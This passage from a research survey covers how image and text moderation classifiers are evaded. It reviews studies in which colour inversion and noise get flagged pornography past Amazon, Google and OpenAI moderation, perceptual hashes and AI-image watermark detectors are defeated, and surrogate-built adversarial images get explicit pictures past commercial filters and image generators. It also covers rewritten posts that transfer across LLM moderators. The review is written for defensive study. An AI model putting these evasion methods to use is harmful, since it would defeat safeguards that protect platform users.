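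*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) shows that small harmful perturbations exist even when a network's weights are random, which is a problem for any explanation based only on learned features. This points back to geometry as a cause, and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) supports that explanation with experiments in which the number of input values drives the weakness.

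A newer hypothesis is that networks are vulnerable to small pixel changes because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has internal dimensions by letting them overlap. A small push on one feature then disturbs others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found in small artificial models that changing the overlap changed the resistance to attack and that adversarial training changed the overlap. In a standard image network, they showed only the second effect. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that overlap is enough to cause the vulnerability but that the vulnerability can also arise without it.

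*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) instead attributes adversarial examples to the difference between machine and human perception. It argues that the images a network accepts as one concept can vary in far too many directions, so some look like something else to people. Resistance to small perturbations doesn't remove this difference. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) showed 60 people images designed to make such resistant classifiers disagree with one another. Seventeen other resistant classifiers that weren't used to make the images agreed with a given person 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

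## Ordinary image edits, overlays and crops

Calculating a pixel change that fools a classifier requires the model's weights, and many people who want to post a banned picture have only an image editor. They can blur the picture, remove its colour, lay a pattern over it or crop it without knowing anything about the classifier, and sometimes this changes the label.

### Why an edit can work without any calculation

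Small random changes rarely fool a classifier because their effects on the score mostly cancel out. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this on seven image safety classifiers with public weights. Five were conventional classifiers, most of them built on CLIP, and two were the vision-language models LLaVA and InstructBLIP. For each classifier, the team sampled 500 images that the classifier labelled correctly and changed the pixel values by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is under three brightness levels. The table gives the share of ordinary web images that each classifier still labelled correctly.

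| Classifier | Random noise | One gradient step | Repeated gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five conventional classifiers | 99.9–100% | 10.5–70.7% | 0–0.2% |
| LLaVA | 94.5% | 78.4% | 71.2% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.5% | 62.1% | 47.2% |

LLaVA's 71.2% probably reflects a weak attack, since a stronger one by Malik and colleagues, with about three times the budget, broke the model completely. But random noise of this size had almost no effect on any of the seven models.

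Ordinary edits are much larger than this noise, and most of them change the whole picture in a consistent direction. A blur, for example, weakens every sharp edge at once, so a classifier that relies on edges loses that evidence across the whole picture.

Images like the edited picture may also have been rare or absent in the classifier's training data. Developers adjust the weights until the scores are right on the training images, but this doesn't ensure a correct score for a photographic negative if those images included few or none. Some prohibited pictures will therefore score below the threshold, and some harmless ones may score above it. People, by contrast, can recognise a dog in a negative, a sketch or a blurry snapshot without learning each version separately.

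Qu and colleagues tested this with two features common in AI-made pictures, a painted look and a grid of smaller images. They took photographs of sexual or violent content that three classifiers had caught, restyled them as oil paintings at six strengths, and rebuilt them as grids of up to four by four. After they discarded pictures whose content had changed, 17 originals and 153 variations remained. All three classifiers were trained on photographs, and they generally caught fewer pictures as the style got stronger or the grid got finer. The sample was small, but the result fits the training-data explanation.

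### Three commercial services and seven edits

Platforms that don't build their own classifiers can use another company's. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, sent about 600,000 queries to Amazon Rekognition, Google Cloud SafeSearch and OpenAI's free omni-moderation. They made seven simple edits with a standard software library. Four can be made stronger or weaker: two kinds of blur, random noise, and "salt and pepper", which turns a random share of the pixels black or white. The other three are fixed: removing the colour, swapping the red, green and blue values, and inverting the colours to make a negative.

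The team first submitted each picture unaltered and counted successes only among the pictures that the service flagged. Out of 1,000 pornographic images, Amazon flagged 962, Google 985 and OpenAI 912. Amazon and Google return categories with confidence levels instead of a yes or no, so the researchers chose to count an image as flagged if Amazon returned any label, or if Google rated any relevant category "likely" or "very likely". A platform with a different rule would get different rates.

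Strong enough noise will get any picture past a classifier by destroying it, so the team limited how much the adjustable edits could change a picture. They measured the change with MS-SSIM, a similarity score that compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of light and dark in two versions of a picture, patch by patch and at several levels of zoom. Identical pictures score 1. For each picture and edit, the researchers used the strongest version that still met the limit. For example, if five strengths of noise gave a picture scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.72, 0.61 and 0.48, and the limit was 0.6, they would use the fourth version and record whether it got past the classifier.

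The limit only roughly reflects whether people can still recognise an image. A photograph with inverted colours would score very badly on it, because every light patch turns dark, yet most viewers can still tell what it shows. The team reported results for the three fixed edits without applying a limit.

They tested all three services on pornography. Because of the cost, they tested only OpenAI's service on two further sets. One contained 3,010 images from UnsafeBench's sexual content, violence and self-harm categories. The other contained 11,605 memes from Hateful Memes, a collection published by Meta in which the harm can come from the combination of picture and words.

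| | Amazon, pornography | Google, pornography | OpenAI, pornography | OpenAI, UnsafeBench | OpenAI, memes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images first flagged | 962 | 985 | 912 | 704 | 1,337 |
| Passed after removing colour | 1.8% | 1.1% | 4.2% | 16.3% | 13.6% |
| Passed after swapping colour values | 3.1% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 16.9% | 14.1% |
| Passed after inverting colours | 44.0% | 6.3% | 8.1% | 34.7% | 21.5% |
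| Passed after salt and pepper, similarity at least 0.6 | 45.5% | 31.7% | 30.4% | – | – |

Colour inversion got 423 pornographic images past Amazon's service but only 62 past Google's and 74 past OpenAI's. Removing the colour barely worked on any of them. Inversion may have worked better because black-and-white photographs are common on the web, and therefore in training data, while negatives are rare. Amazon publishes too little about its model for outsiders to check this explanation.

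On OpenAI's service, the same edits worked several times as often on UnsafeBench as on pornography. Averaged over all the edits, self-harm was consistently the easiest UnsafeBench category to get through, followed by sexual content, and violence was the hardest at most similarity limits. A platform that tested only pornography would overestimate how well the service handles self-harm.

Some of the gap may come from how the study counts evasions. Alecci and colleagues did not trust the datasets' labels, so they used each service's own verdict as the starting point. This separates the effect of an edit from the service's ordinary mistakes. But UnsafeBench also contains harmless pictures, and if a service wrongly flagged one and then let the edited version through, the study counted a successful evasion. Borderline pictures, which change label easily, are probably also more common in UnsafeBench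 than among 1,000 plainly pornographic images.

According to OpenAI's documentation, the service checks for hate and harassment only in text inputs, and the researchers submitted each meme as an image. The service flagged just 11.5% of the memes, presumably for violence or sexual content. The 21.5% in the table is therefore weak evidence of how well an edit hides hate.

A further test dropped the similarity limit and counted an edit as successful if any tested strength got a pornographic image past OpenAI's service. Noise worked on every image, salt and pepper on 99.6%, and the two blurs on 86% and 89%. These figures include images too damaged to be worth posting. For noise and for salt and pepper, the median image first passed at about 40% of the maximum strength.

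The study did not have viewers judge whether the edited pictures still served their purpose, and it did not measure how the edits affect harmless pictures. Its evidence that ordinary edits can evade classifiers is still strong, because none of the edits used feedback from the services, and the salt-and-pepper edit got at least 30% of the flagged pornography past each service with one try per picture.

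### Training on some edits to resist others

Developers can train a classifier on edited pictures, but someone will then use an edit that isn't in the training set. Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023) measured this problem at Google in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*. Their models are several years old, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the benchmark's design is still useful.

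One set of 22 image edits resembles what people had uploaded to get past Google's own image classifiers. Some change the colours or warp the picture. Others shrink it and place it on top of another photograph, or cover it with icons, text or a half-transparent second image. A few use machine learning, for instance to repaint the picture in the style of a classical painting. Researchers have also collected pictures altered to evade classifiers from criminal advertising.

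The pictures came from ImageNet, and models had to sort them into 16 broad groups, such as dogs, boats and clocks, because even people struggle to tell terrier breeds apart under a heavy overlay. The team looked for settings that sharply reduced one strong model's accuracy, then checked 50 examples of each edit by eye, allowing at most two to become unrecognisable. They held back three of the 22 edits for testing. One puts a coloured pattern over a grey version of the picture, one lowers the contrast by different amounts in triangular areas, and one places the picture inside a photograph, for example on a phone's screen. A model was counted as correct on a picture only if it was right under all three edits, which imitates an attacker who tries each in turn.

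The best of 38 existing models, a vision transformer, scored about 62%. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same type. Some pictures were beyond recognition, so a perfect score wasn't possible, but the team estimated from combinations of models that more than 80% was realistic.

The researchers then trained models on the other 19 edits. Even small networks became accurate on those 19 without losing accuracy on unaltered pictures, but they improved much less on the three held-back edits. A ResNet-200 trained on all 19 did clearly worse on these three than large models that had not trained on any of the edits. Training on one edit helped mainly with similar edits, and not always equally in both directions. Training on pictures placed inside a photograph raised accuracy on pictures placed over a blurred background by more than 30 points, but the reverse gained less than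 10.

Models adversarially trained to withstand invisible pixel changes of up to 4/255 did worse on the held-out edits than models without that training. Resistance to invisible changes is therefore not evidence that a model will resist an overlay.

### Fingerprints of known images

Platforms also keep lists of banned pictures so that they can block re-uploads. They find matches with perceptual hashing, which turns a picture into a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same after small edits. An exact file comparison would miss a picture saved in another format, because the file changes. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) describes the older kind of perceptual hashing, used in Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Facebook's PDQ, in which the program divides the picture into squares, converts it to black and white, and measures the shading of the squares.

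A simplified version divides a picture into an 8 by 8 grid of squares and writes 1 for each square that is brighter than the average and 0 for each that is darker, which gives a 64-bit fingerprint. Compressing the picture hardly changes the brightness of a whole square, so only a few bits flip. Two pictures count as a match if the share of bits that differ between their fingerprints is below a threshold. In the security research that Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021) surveyed in *It's Not What It Looks Like*, most thresholds were between 0.1 and 0.4.

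As with a spam filter, a looser threshold catches more edited copies but also matches more unrelated pictures. If the bits of unrelated pictures matched at random, like coin flips, a threshold of 0.2, or up to 12 differing bits, would match about one unrelated pair in four million. A threshold of 0.4, or up to 25 bits, would match about one in twenty. Real fingerprints don't fit this model exactly, but a platform that compares millions of uploads with a long list has to keep the threshold low, which limits how much editing it can tolerate.

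Hao and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this gap. Using only a hashing program on their own computers, they made images that looked nearly the same as the originals but had very different fingerprints, then tested them on four reverse image search engines. The originals' sources disappeared from the first page of results for every image on TinEye and Bing, and for 64% of images on Google. These results date from 2021 and concern search engines, whose owners have different aims from moderation teams.

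Newer systems compute the fingerprint with a neural network. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them in *Double Down on Defense*. Ordinary edits such as compression, cropping and rotation broke the match at most 0.8% of the time for any system. Changes calculated to break the match succeeded 98.6% of the time on average with white-box access and 20.6% with black-box access. A fingerprint can resist ordinary edits better than a classifier can because it only has to recognise one particular picture, not decide what the picture shows.

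Sun and colleagues also propose a defence that cut those two rates to 11.8% and 1.3%. The platform slightly alters each picture before publishing it, to make its fingerprint more stable, and later compares many noisy copies of the picture and the upload. In the black-box case, the second step alone cut evasion only from 20.6% to 18.0%. This limits the defence's use against harmful pictures, because the first step suits a photographer's copyrighted picture much better than a harmful one, which other people will usually have spread before a platform can alter it.

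The defence also weakened the matching against ordinary edits. On average across the eight systems, the share of matches broken by compression, cropping and similar edits rose from about 0.25% to 6%. For one system it rose from 0.5% to 23.6%. If most people who re-upload banned pictures only crop or rotate them, the defence could leave the platform worse off. One of the eight systems matched every pair of unrelated pictures in the test, so its low evasion rates are uninformative, but they are included in the averages.

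### Detectors of AI-made images

Some AI companies put an invisible watermark in every picture their software makes, which a detector can later check for. In July 2026, Meta launched an image generator, Muse Image, and a preview version of such a detector. Vyas and Davis (2026) tested the detector for Reuters in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images*. It identified all 40 of their Muse Image pictures when they were whole, but missed 22 of them (55%) after they were cropped to between a third and a half of their original size.

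With only 40 pictures, the real miss rate for such crops could be from about 40% to 70%. Meta said on its website that the tool could identify cropped images. When Reuters asked about the results, Meta answered that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the signal. The effect of a crop depends on how the company designed the watermark. A missing watermark also proves little, because genuine photographs don't have one and some generators don't add one.

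Detectors of AI-generated images that don't rely on a watermark look for traces that the generator leaves by accident, often in detail too fine for people to notice. An edit that nobody notices can erase these traces, whereas hiding what a picture shows from a moderation classifier usually takes a visible edit. *Structured Local Differential Modeling for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) found that compression and blur did the most damage to small detectors of this kind.

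Compression lowers some detectors' accuracy more than others'. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) compares four existing detectors with its own, CuRe, under increasing JPEG compression. The figures average the accuracy on real pictures and the accuracy on AI-made ones, so guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | JPEG quality 100 | Quality 70 | Quality 30 |
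|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 74.7% | 73.2% | 64.8% |
| DRCT | 73.4% | 71.1% | 64.7% |
| DDA | 85.0% | 77.2% | 70.5% |
| GAPL | 91.3% | 85.8% | 74.7% |
| CuRe | 92.8% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

Commercial detectors can stay fairly accurate overall after such edits and still miss many AI-made pictures. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) reports that Sightengine kept at least 69% accuracy and Hive at least 88% after blur, compression or an added spot of light. But Sightengine's accuracy on blurred pictures came mostly from rarely flagging real ones, and it caught only 41% of the AI-made ones. When the researchers instead restored the natural fine detail in the background of AI-edited pictures, Sightengine caught 12%. The detectors had apparently learned to respond more to the faint traces that AI editing leaves across the whole picture than to the part the AI had changed.

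Pictures on the internet have often been edited several times. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, imitated this by applying up to five edits in a row, drawn from a set of 35. They measured each detector by the chance that it scores an AI-made picture higher than a real one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On the hardest edited set, the best off-the-shelf conventional detector reached 0.550. The best one they trained on their own data reached 0.752, although its training left out several kinds of edit that appeared in the test.

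Much of the loss came from false positives, in which the detectors classified edited photographs as AI-made. This indirectly helps evaders, because an operator who raises the threshold to protect honest photographers also lets more AI-made pictures through.

Finding edits to try takes little skill. *WildFakeToolBench* (2026) used AI to turn advice from forums, software repositories and photography tutorials into 156 working image tools. None of them needs a powerful graphics chip or feedback from a detector.

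Cropping, which so often defeated Meta's reader, can help other detectors. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 600 AI-made or AI-edited pictures that had circulated as evidence for claims about public events, along with 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. For 37% of the fakes, at least three quarters of the detectors classified the picture as real. After cropping, most of the specialised detectors caught more of the fakes, while most general-purpose models that process both pictures and text caught fewer. One possible reason is that specialised detectors often shrink large pictures before processing them, and a crop needs less shrinking, so it keeps more of the fine traces.

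## Evasions that carry over from one classifier to another

Companies such as Amazon and OpenAI keep their classifiers' weights private, so outsiders can't use those weights to calculate pixel changes. Outsiders can instead prepare the evasion on a surrogate model and hope that it also works on the private classifier.

### The surrogate method

The attacker can download a surrogate classifier or train one on data similar to the target's training data, and may not query the target before submitting the finished evasion.

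A spammer with no access to the five-word filter can train another on public spam and ordinary mail. The new filter will probably also give "thanks" and "regards" negative weights, because polite words are common in legitimate mail everywhere. If the training mail includes a gardening newsletter, the new filter may also give "tulip" a weight of −1.5. Padding spam with "thanks" can then get it past both filters, but padding it with "tulip" works only on the spammer's own.

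Developing an evasion on several surrogate models at once helps to filter out changes that affect only one of them. Suppose one change lowers the first surrogate's score by 0.6 and doesn't affect the second's, while another lowers both scores by 0.35. An attacker with only the first surrogate would pick the first change. An attacker who adds up the effects on both would pick the second (0.7 against 0.6), which is more likely to work on a third model because it already lowers the score on two.

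*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which alters images to get AI agents past price limits, measured how often changes prepared on other models also worked on GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024. Changes prepared on either of two open vision-language models succeeded 13% or 16% of the time, depending on the model. Changes prepared on both together succeeded 41% of the time, and adding two more models raised this only to 45%.

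Preparing changes on several surrogates improves transfer only if the surrogates differ from one another. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) prepared changes on one, three, five or seven copies of the same image network that differed only in their random seeds. Using more copies made no clear difference to how well the changes transferred.

Adversarial training may also make a surrogate more useful to an attacker. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), changes prepared on adversarially trained classifiers lowered other models' accuracy more than changes prepared on ordinary ones. A likely reason is that adversarial training pushes a model towards features that survive small changes, and other models are more likely to use those features too. The test used 2,000 photographs and let each pixel value change by up to 16 brightness levels, which is a fairly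 large limit.

### Why models share mistakes

Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with mislabelled photographs suggests one reason evasions carry over from one classifier to another. If faint pixel patterns really help to identify cats, two networks trained on similar photographs will tend to learn the same patterns, and a change that disturbs those patterns will mislead both.

According to Gupta and colleagues, networks trained on similar data for a similar task learn to give similar outputs for the same input, even if they compute those outputs differently. They argue that a change to the input can therefore transfer from one network to another, while a change made directly to a network's internal numbers usually can't.

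Two networks can give the same score to every picture but respond differently to the same change in their internal numbers. Suppose one network turns a picture into the numbers (3, 1) and gives them weights of 1 and 2, so the score is 3 + 2 = 5. Another stores the same numbers in the opposite order, as (1, 3), with weights of 2 and 1, so its score is also 5. The two networks always give the same score, so any change to the picture that fools one fools the other. But if an attacker subtracts 1 from the second internal number in each network, the first network's score falls by 2, to 3, while the second's falls by 1, to 4.

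Real networks use hundreds or thousands of such numbers, and the mismatch gets much worse. Gupta and colleagues worked out what happens if the second network's internal numbers are a random rotation of the first's. The best internal attack on the first network then has, on average, no effect on the second. Half the time it pushes the score the wrong way, and the typical size of the effect, as a share of the effect on the first network, is about

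√(2 / (πH))

where H is how many internal numbers there are. With 1,000 of them, the share is about 2.5%.

Their experiments with copies of one network fit this. Each copy classified about 95% of the photographs in CIFAR-10 correctly. Pixel changes worked about as well or slightly less well on copies the attack had not used, while changes to the internal numbers lost most of their effect. Changes to the internal numbers in the earliest layer sometimes transferred, perhaps because the copies had not yet diverged much by that layer.

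### The transfer ratio

The transfer ratio measures how much of an attack's success carries over:

transfer ratio = success rate on the target / success rate on the source

The source is the model on which the attacker prepared the evasion. The ratio of the evasion's success rate on another classifier to its success rate on the source means little unless both rates are given, because 0.9 could describe a fall from 90% to 81% or from 10% to 9%.

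Jian and colleagues ran this test on the rewritten Chinese posts from EvoHarmBench. They took 1,000 final rewrites prepared against each of three moderators and submitted them unchanged to the other two. As before, a rewrite succeeded if it passed with its meaning still recognisable. The last column of the table is the target's miss rate on the full set of original posts.

| Source | Target | Success on source | Success on target | Transfer ratio | Target's misses without rewriting |
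|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.6% | 50.3% | 0.66 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6% | 55.4% | 0.72 | 37.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | 72.3% | 48.7% | 0.67 | 31.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 52.9% | 0.73 | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | 75.0% | 52.8% | 0.70 | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 52.5% | 0.70 | 36.2% |

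In the first row, the ratio is 50.3 / 76.6, or 0.66. All six ratios are between 0.66 and 0.73, a surprisingly narrow range for models from three different companies.

The ratios make transfer look stronger than it was, because the targets already missed about a third of the original posts. Claude missed 36.2% of them, so the rewrites prepared against GPT-5.5 raised its miss rate by about 14 percentage points, compared with about 45 points for GPT-5.5 itself. That means 31% of the gain carried over. The same calculation gives 41% to 56% for the other five pairs. These shares are approximate, since the rewrites were a sample and the miss rates come from all 5,002 posts.

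At most 66% of the rewrites that beat GPT-5.5 also beat Claude. The true share is probably lower than this ratio, because Claude's 50.3% may include rewrites that failed on GPT-5.5. But even a much lower share would matter to a spammer, who could develop a rewriting method against a moderator they can query freely and then use it on a platform that gives them no feedback.

### Public image models against commercial systems

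In May 2026, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues at ETH Zurich reported in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that old, simple image attacks transfer to leading commercial models. They used existing attacks because they wanted to know how little an attacker needs. They developed the attack images on several public versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions.

For each test, they chose a source picture, which people would see, and a target, which was another picture or a short phrase. They then changed the source in repeated gradient steps to make its representation resemble the target's in all the surrogates at once. In most tests, no pixel value could change by more than 8 levels out of 255. They also applied various transformations to the picture during the calculation, which makes the result depend less on the details of any one surrogate.

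The team tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick, along with image generators from three companies and two commercial filters for explicit images. The table shows the tests for which they reported success rates on a set of pictures.

| Test | Altered pictures | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of famous historical events | 8, with five tries each | The model calls the event fake | 37.5–100% across six models |
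| Photographs of public figures | 90 | The model names the other person the team chose | 22.2–54.4% across four models |
| Photographs of public figures | 90 | The model doesn't name the right person | 84.4–95.6% across four models |
| Explicit images, commercial filters | 100 | The filter doesn't flag the picture | 100% on both filters |
| Explicit images, image generators | 100 | The generator accepts an edit that it refused for the original | 82–94% across three generators |
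| An edit that one generator refused for pictures of women but not of men | 100 | The generator accepts the edit | 81% |
| An edit that one generator refused for public figures | 100 | The generator accepts the edit | 86% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the hardest to mislead about the historical photographs, and a Gemini model was the easiest. The tests on public figures excluded GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because they decline to identify people. In those tests, hiding who was in a picture succeeded much more often than making the model name a particular other person, and an evader only needs to hide the person's identity.

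The filter test started from 10 explicit images. Both commercial filters had flagged all 10 with an average confidence of over 98%, and all three image generators had refused to make cartoon versions. The team altered each image in 10 ways, each to resemble a picture of a different toy. The filters then labelled all 100 versions neutral, with an average confidence of about 91%.

This is an attack success rate of 100%, with no queries needed to prepare the changes, but it rests on only 10 originals. Both filters are small commercial services, so the result doesn't show how large platforms' moderation systems would do. The image generators' acceptance rates also differed by 4 to 24 percentage points between the two kinds of toy the team used.

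The image generators drew the original content rather than the toy. The team checked the cartoons by hand and found them still explicit. For the two tests of other rules, they checked a random 15% of the results. The generator had edited the original women, and most of the pictures of public figures showed the right person, though some resembled them only loosely. According to the team, the part of the system that decides whether to accept a request uses the altered representation, while the part that draws the picture uses the visible content. An attacker can therefore change the decision and still get the original content.

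The attack needs larger changes than a white-box attack. It almost never got a model to name the chosen person when changes were limited to 4 levels, and it worked much better at 16 levels than at 8. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar's white-box attack on Qwen3-VL fully replaced the content of 38% of pictures at 4 levels, although on a different test. At 8 levels, the ETH Zurich team's changes are sometimes noticeable, especially in high-resolution pictures. Noticeable changes may be a problem for someone trying to fool an attentive reader, but someone posting banned pictures can accept them.

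Pictures with prominent text were also harder to attack, probably because the models read text well. Even when the team raised the limit to 32 levels for packages of medicine, the models still often mentioned the original text. Altering only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article failed on every model. Altering the whole screenshot worked unless the question pointed the model to the text. Memes and scam adverts, which usually contain a lot of text, may therefore be harder to get past a moderator this way than plain photographs.

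The ETH Zurich team calls its success rates lower bounds because a real attacker could test several versions on a private account and post only the one that works. But the team chose its source pictures and targets by hand, and a less careful attacker might do worse.

### Changing what a model perceives

The ETH Zurich attack makes a model respond as if it had been shown a different picture. The answer fits that picture and follows the model's policy. Attacks of this kind transfer well between models, apparently because many models represent what is in a picture in similar ways.

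The team started from random noise instead of a photograph and adjusted it to match a phrase about a public figure smoking. The result contained a recognisable smoking figure and fragments of the words, which suggests that the changes carry a meaning several models can pick up, rather than exploiting a quirk of one. When three commercial models received an original picture and its altered version side by side, they described the two as showing different people. When the team asked which one someone had manipulated, all three correctly chose the altered one because of its visible noise.

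Images altered to override a model's instructions, by contrast, have generally transferred poorly from one model to another. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to how many vision-language models process images. The language part receives only the numbers that the vision encoder produces from the pixels, and each model arranges those numbers in its own way. An attack that depends on steering the language part therefore has to fit a particular model's arrangement, whereas an attack on perception only has to make the picture resemble something else, which each model's encoder then translates into its own arrangement.

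If this explanation is right, evasions should also transfer better between models that represent inputs in similar ways, and Gupta and colleagues found that they did. A company that builds its moderation classifier on a public encoder such as CLIP is therefore easier to attack this way than one that trains its own encoder.

### When the surrogate doesn't match

Researchers often test transfer between models trained on the same data, which makes the attacker's job unrealistically easy. When Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, tried to attack commercial services, they had to train a surrogate without knowing the target's training data, its architecture (the design of the network), or the balance between the classes in its training set.

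Their study, named DUMB after those three factors, covers all eight combinations of match and mismatch. The team collected pictures from Bing and Google for three simple tasks: telling bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task and picture source, they trained three kinds of network at four levels of class balance, for a total of 72 models. They then ran about 13,000 tests with seven calculated attacks and six simple edits, using only pictures that the source model had classified correctly.

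Architecture mattered most. The calculated attacks worked best when the surrogate and the target were the same kind of network, even if the data or the balance differed, and were often nearly useless when the networks were of different kinds. Simple edits, such as adding noise or a black box over part of the picture, beat the calculated changes in 261 of 1,008 comparisons, mostly when the architectures differed. An attacker who knows nothing about the target may sometimes do better with simple edits than with a poorly matched surrogate.

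Attacks also transferred better on the harder task. They transferred badly on bikes and motorbikes, which the models told apart almost perfectly. On men and women, which the models told apart less accurately, the best attack succeeded almost every time in four of the eight cases. Real moderation is usually closer to the harder task, since many posts are borderline.

Classifiers were easier to push towards the class they had seen more of in training. It was easy to make a classifier trained on 875 pictures of men and 3,500 of women label a man as a woman, and very hard to make it label a woman as a man. Training on equal numbers of both classes reduced this difference. Banned content is usually the rarer class on a platform, so a classifier trained on that natural mix would be easier to push towards "allowed".

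The DUMB study used small tasks and networks that are now old, so its results are better evidence about which factors matter than about current success rates. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, applied the same method to five detectors of AI-altered faces and found much stronger transfer. The best attack used repeated gradient steps. It succeeded 99.6% of the time on its own surrogate and 89.8% of the time on detectors with other architectures, a transfer ratio of 0.90.

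When the test pictures came from a second collection, the same attack succeeded 65.1% of the time with matching architectures and 66.7% with different ones. Serrano and colleagues conclude that attackers don't need the defender's data. Their design doesn't fully support this, because only the test pictures were new, and all the detectors and surrogates had trained on the same collection. The success rates may also be inflated, because they count every altered picture that a detector got wrong, and the detectors were already less accurate on the new pictures before any attack.

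### Commercial services in 2022

Early results were much weaker against real services, where the attacker doesn't know whether the surrogate matches the target model in any respect. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), Mao, Fu and colleagues tested the image recognition services of Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They combined different surrogates, training methods and attacks into 180 settings, applied each to the same 200 pictures, and submitted the resulting 36,000 images to each service.

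Counting successes was difficult because the services return several labels with confidence scores, and their labels don't match the surrogate's. A service might label a picture of a baseball "sports" and "sphere". The team listed acceptable labels for each class and service, ignored labels below a confidence threshold, and counted an error when no acceptable label remained. They also counted how often the service gave the same wrong answer as the surrogate.

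| Service | Any error | Same wrong answer as the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

These are averages over all the settings with one family of surrogates, so they show roughly what an attacker would get by picking a setting at random. They are shares of all altered pictures, and may include some that the service would have misclassified even without the alteration. Mao and colleagues warn against using them to rank the companies, because the classes and the lists of labels affect the results. The services have also changed since 2022.

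Many common beliefs about surrogates did not hold in these tests. No architecture was consistently best. Surrogates pretrained on a large public dataset were more accurate, but they were slightly worse at causing errors in general and only slightly better at causing a specific error. A medium-sized network beat both smaller and larger versions of the same design by about 8 percentage points. Adversarial training of the surrogate had no clear effect, unlike in *Defense That Attacks*.

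Attacks that took one gradient step caused errors about 7 percentage points more often than attacks that repeated the step, although repetition makes an attack stronger on the surrogate itself. Mao and colleagues suggest that the extra steps exploit details that only the surrogate has. Random noise caused more errors than many of the calculated attacks with the same limit on pixel changes. The team raised or lowered each pixel value by a tenth of the full range at random until the surrogate made a mistake, and the resulting pictures caused errors 16.5% to 39.1% of the time.

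The ETH Zurich team did much better four years later, even though its usual limit on the size of the changes was less than a third as large. The choice of surrogates explains the improvement better than the size of the changes does. Mao and colleagues used one network at a time and trained it to recognise 10 classes, while the ETH Zurich team used several models that had learned from huge numbers of captioned pictures. The targets also changed, from services that return labels to general models that probably learned from similar material.

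An attack developed on one model works less often on another as their vision encoders become less similar. In a small test in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, an attack succeeded 82% of the time on CLIP, 52% on a close relative of CLIP, and 39% to 45% on two other encoders.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, tried to reduce this mismatch. Encoders differ in which parts of a picture they rely on, so an attack may use its limited changes on a part that barely affects the target. Their method covers parts of the picture at random, has a vision-language model describe what is left, and concentrates the changes where covering the picture altered the descriptions most. The changes still come from the gradients of several open surrogates.

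An attacker can use an open model as a surrogate for the target, to find which parts of a picture to alter. Pictures altered this way succeeded up to 93% of the time on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no queries to the target beforehand. Querying the target itself raised the best rate to 97%. These are best results, not averages, but the small gap suggests that a good surrogate can replace much of the information an attacker would otherwise have to get from the target.

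## Searching by trial and error, and what each query costs

An attacker without a good surrogate can query the real classifier directly, submitting an altered item, noting the result and altering it again. Lowd and Meek did this to spam filters in 2005, testing one word at a time. A picture can be changed in far more ways than a message, and much of the later research has focused on reducing the number of queries such a search needs.

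### Search with scores

If the classifier returns a score, the attacker can make a random change, keep it if the score falls and undo it if the score rises. This requires no gradients or surrogate model. The best-known version, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), first adds faint vertical stripes to the picture. In each round it then picks a square at a random position and shifts the colour of all its pixels by the full amount allowed. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

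Suppose a prohibited picture scores 0.95, the threshold is 0.5, and the stripes lower the score to 0.81. Adding a square in the top corner raises it to 0.84, so the program removes that square. The next square lowers the score to 0.66, so the program keeps it. Every attempt uses one query, including the failures.

Squares work well because the image networks of the time scanned a picture with small filters, each covering a patch of neighbouring pixels. Shifting a whole patch in the same direction changes a filter's output much more than shifting scattered pixels. Against ResNet-50, the search needed 73 queries on average with squares and 339 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels.

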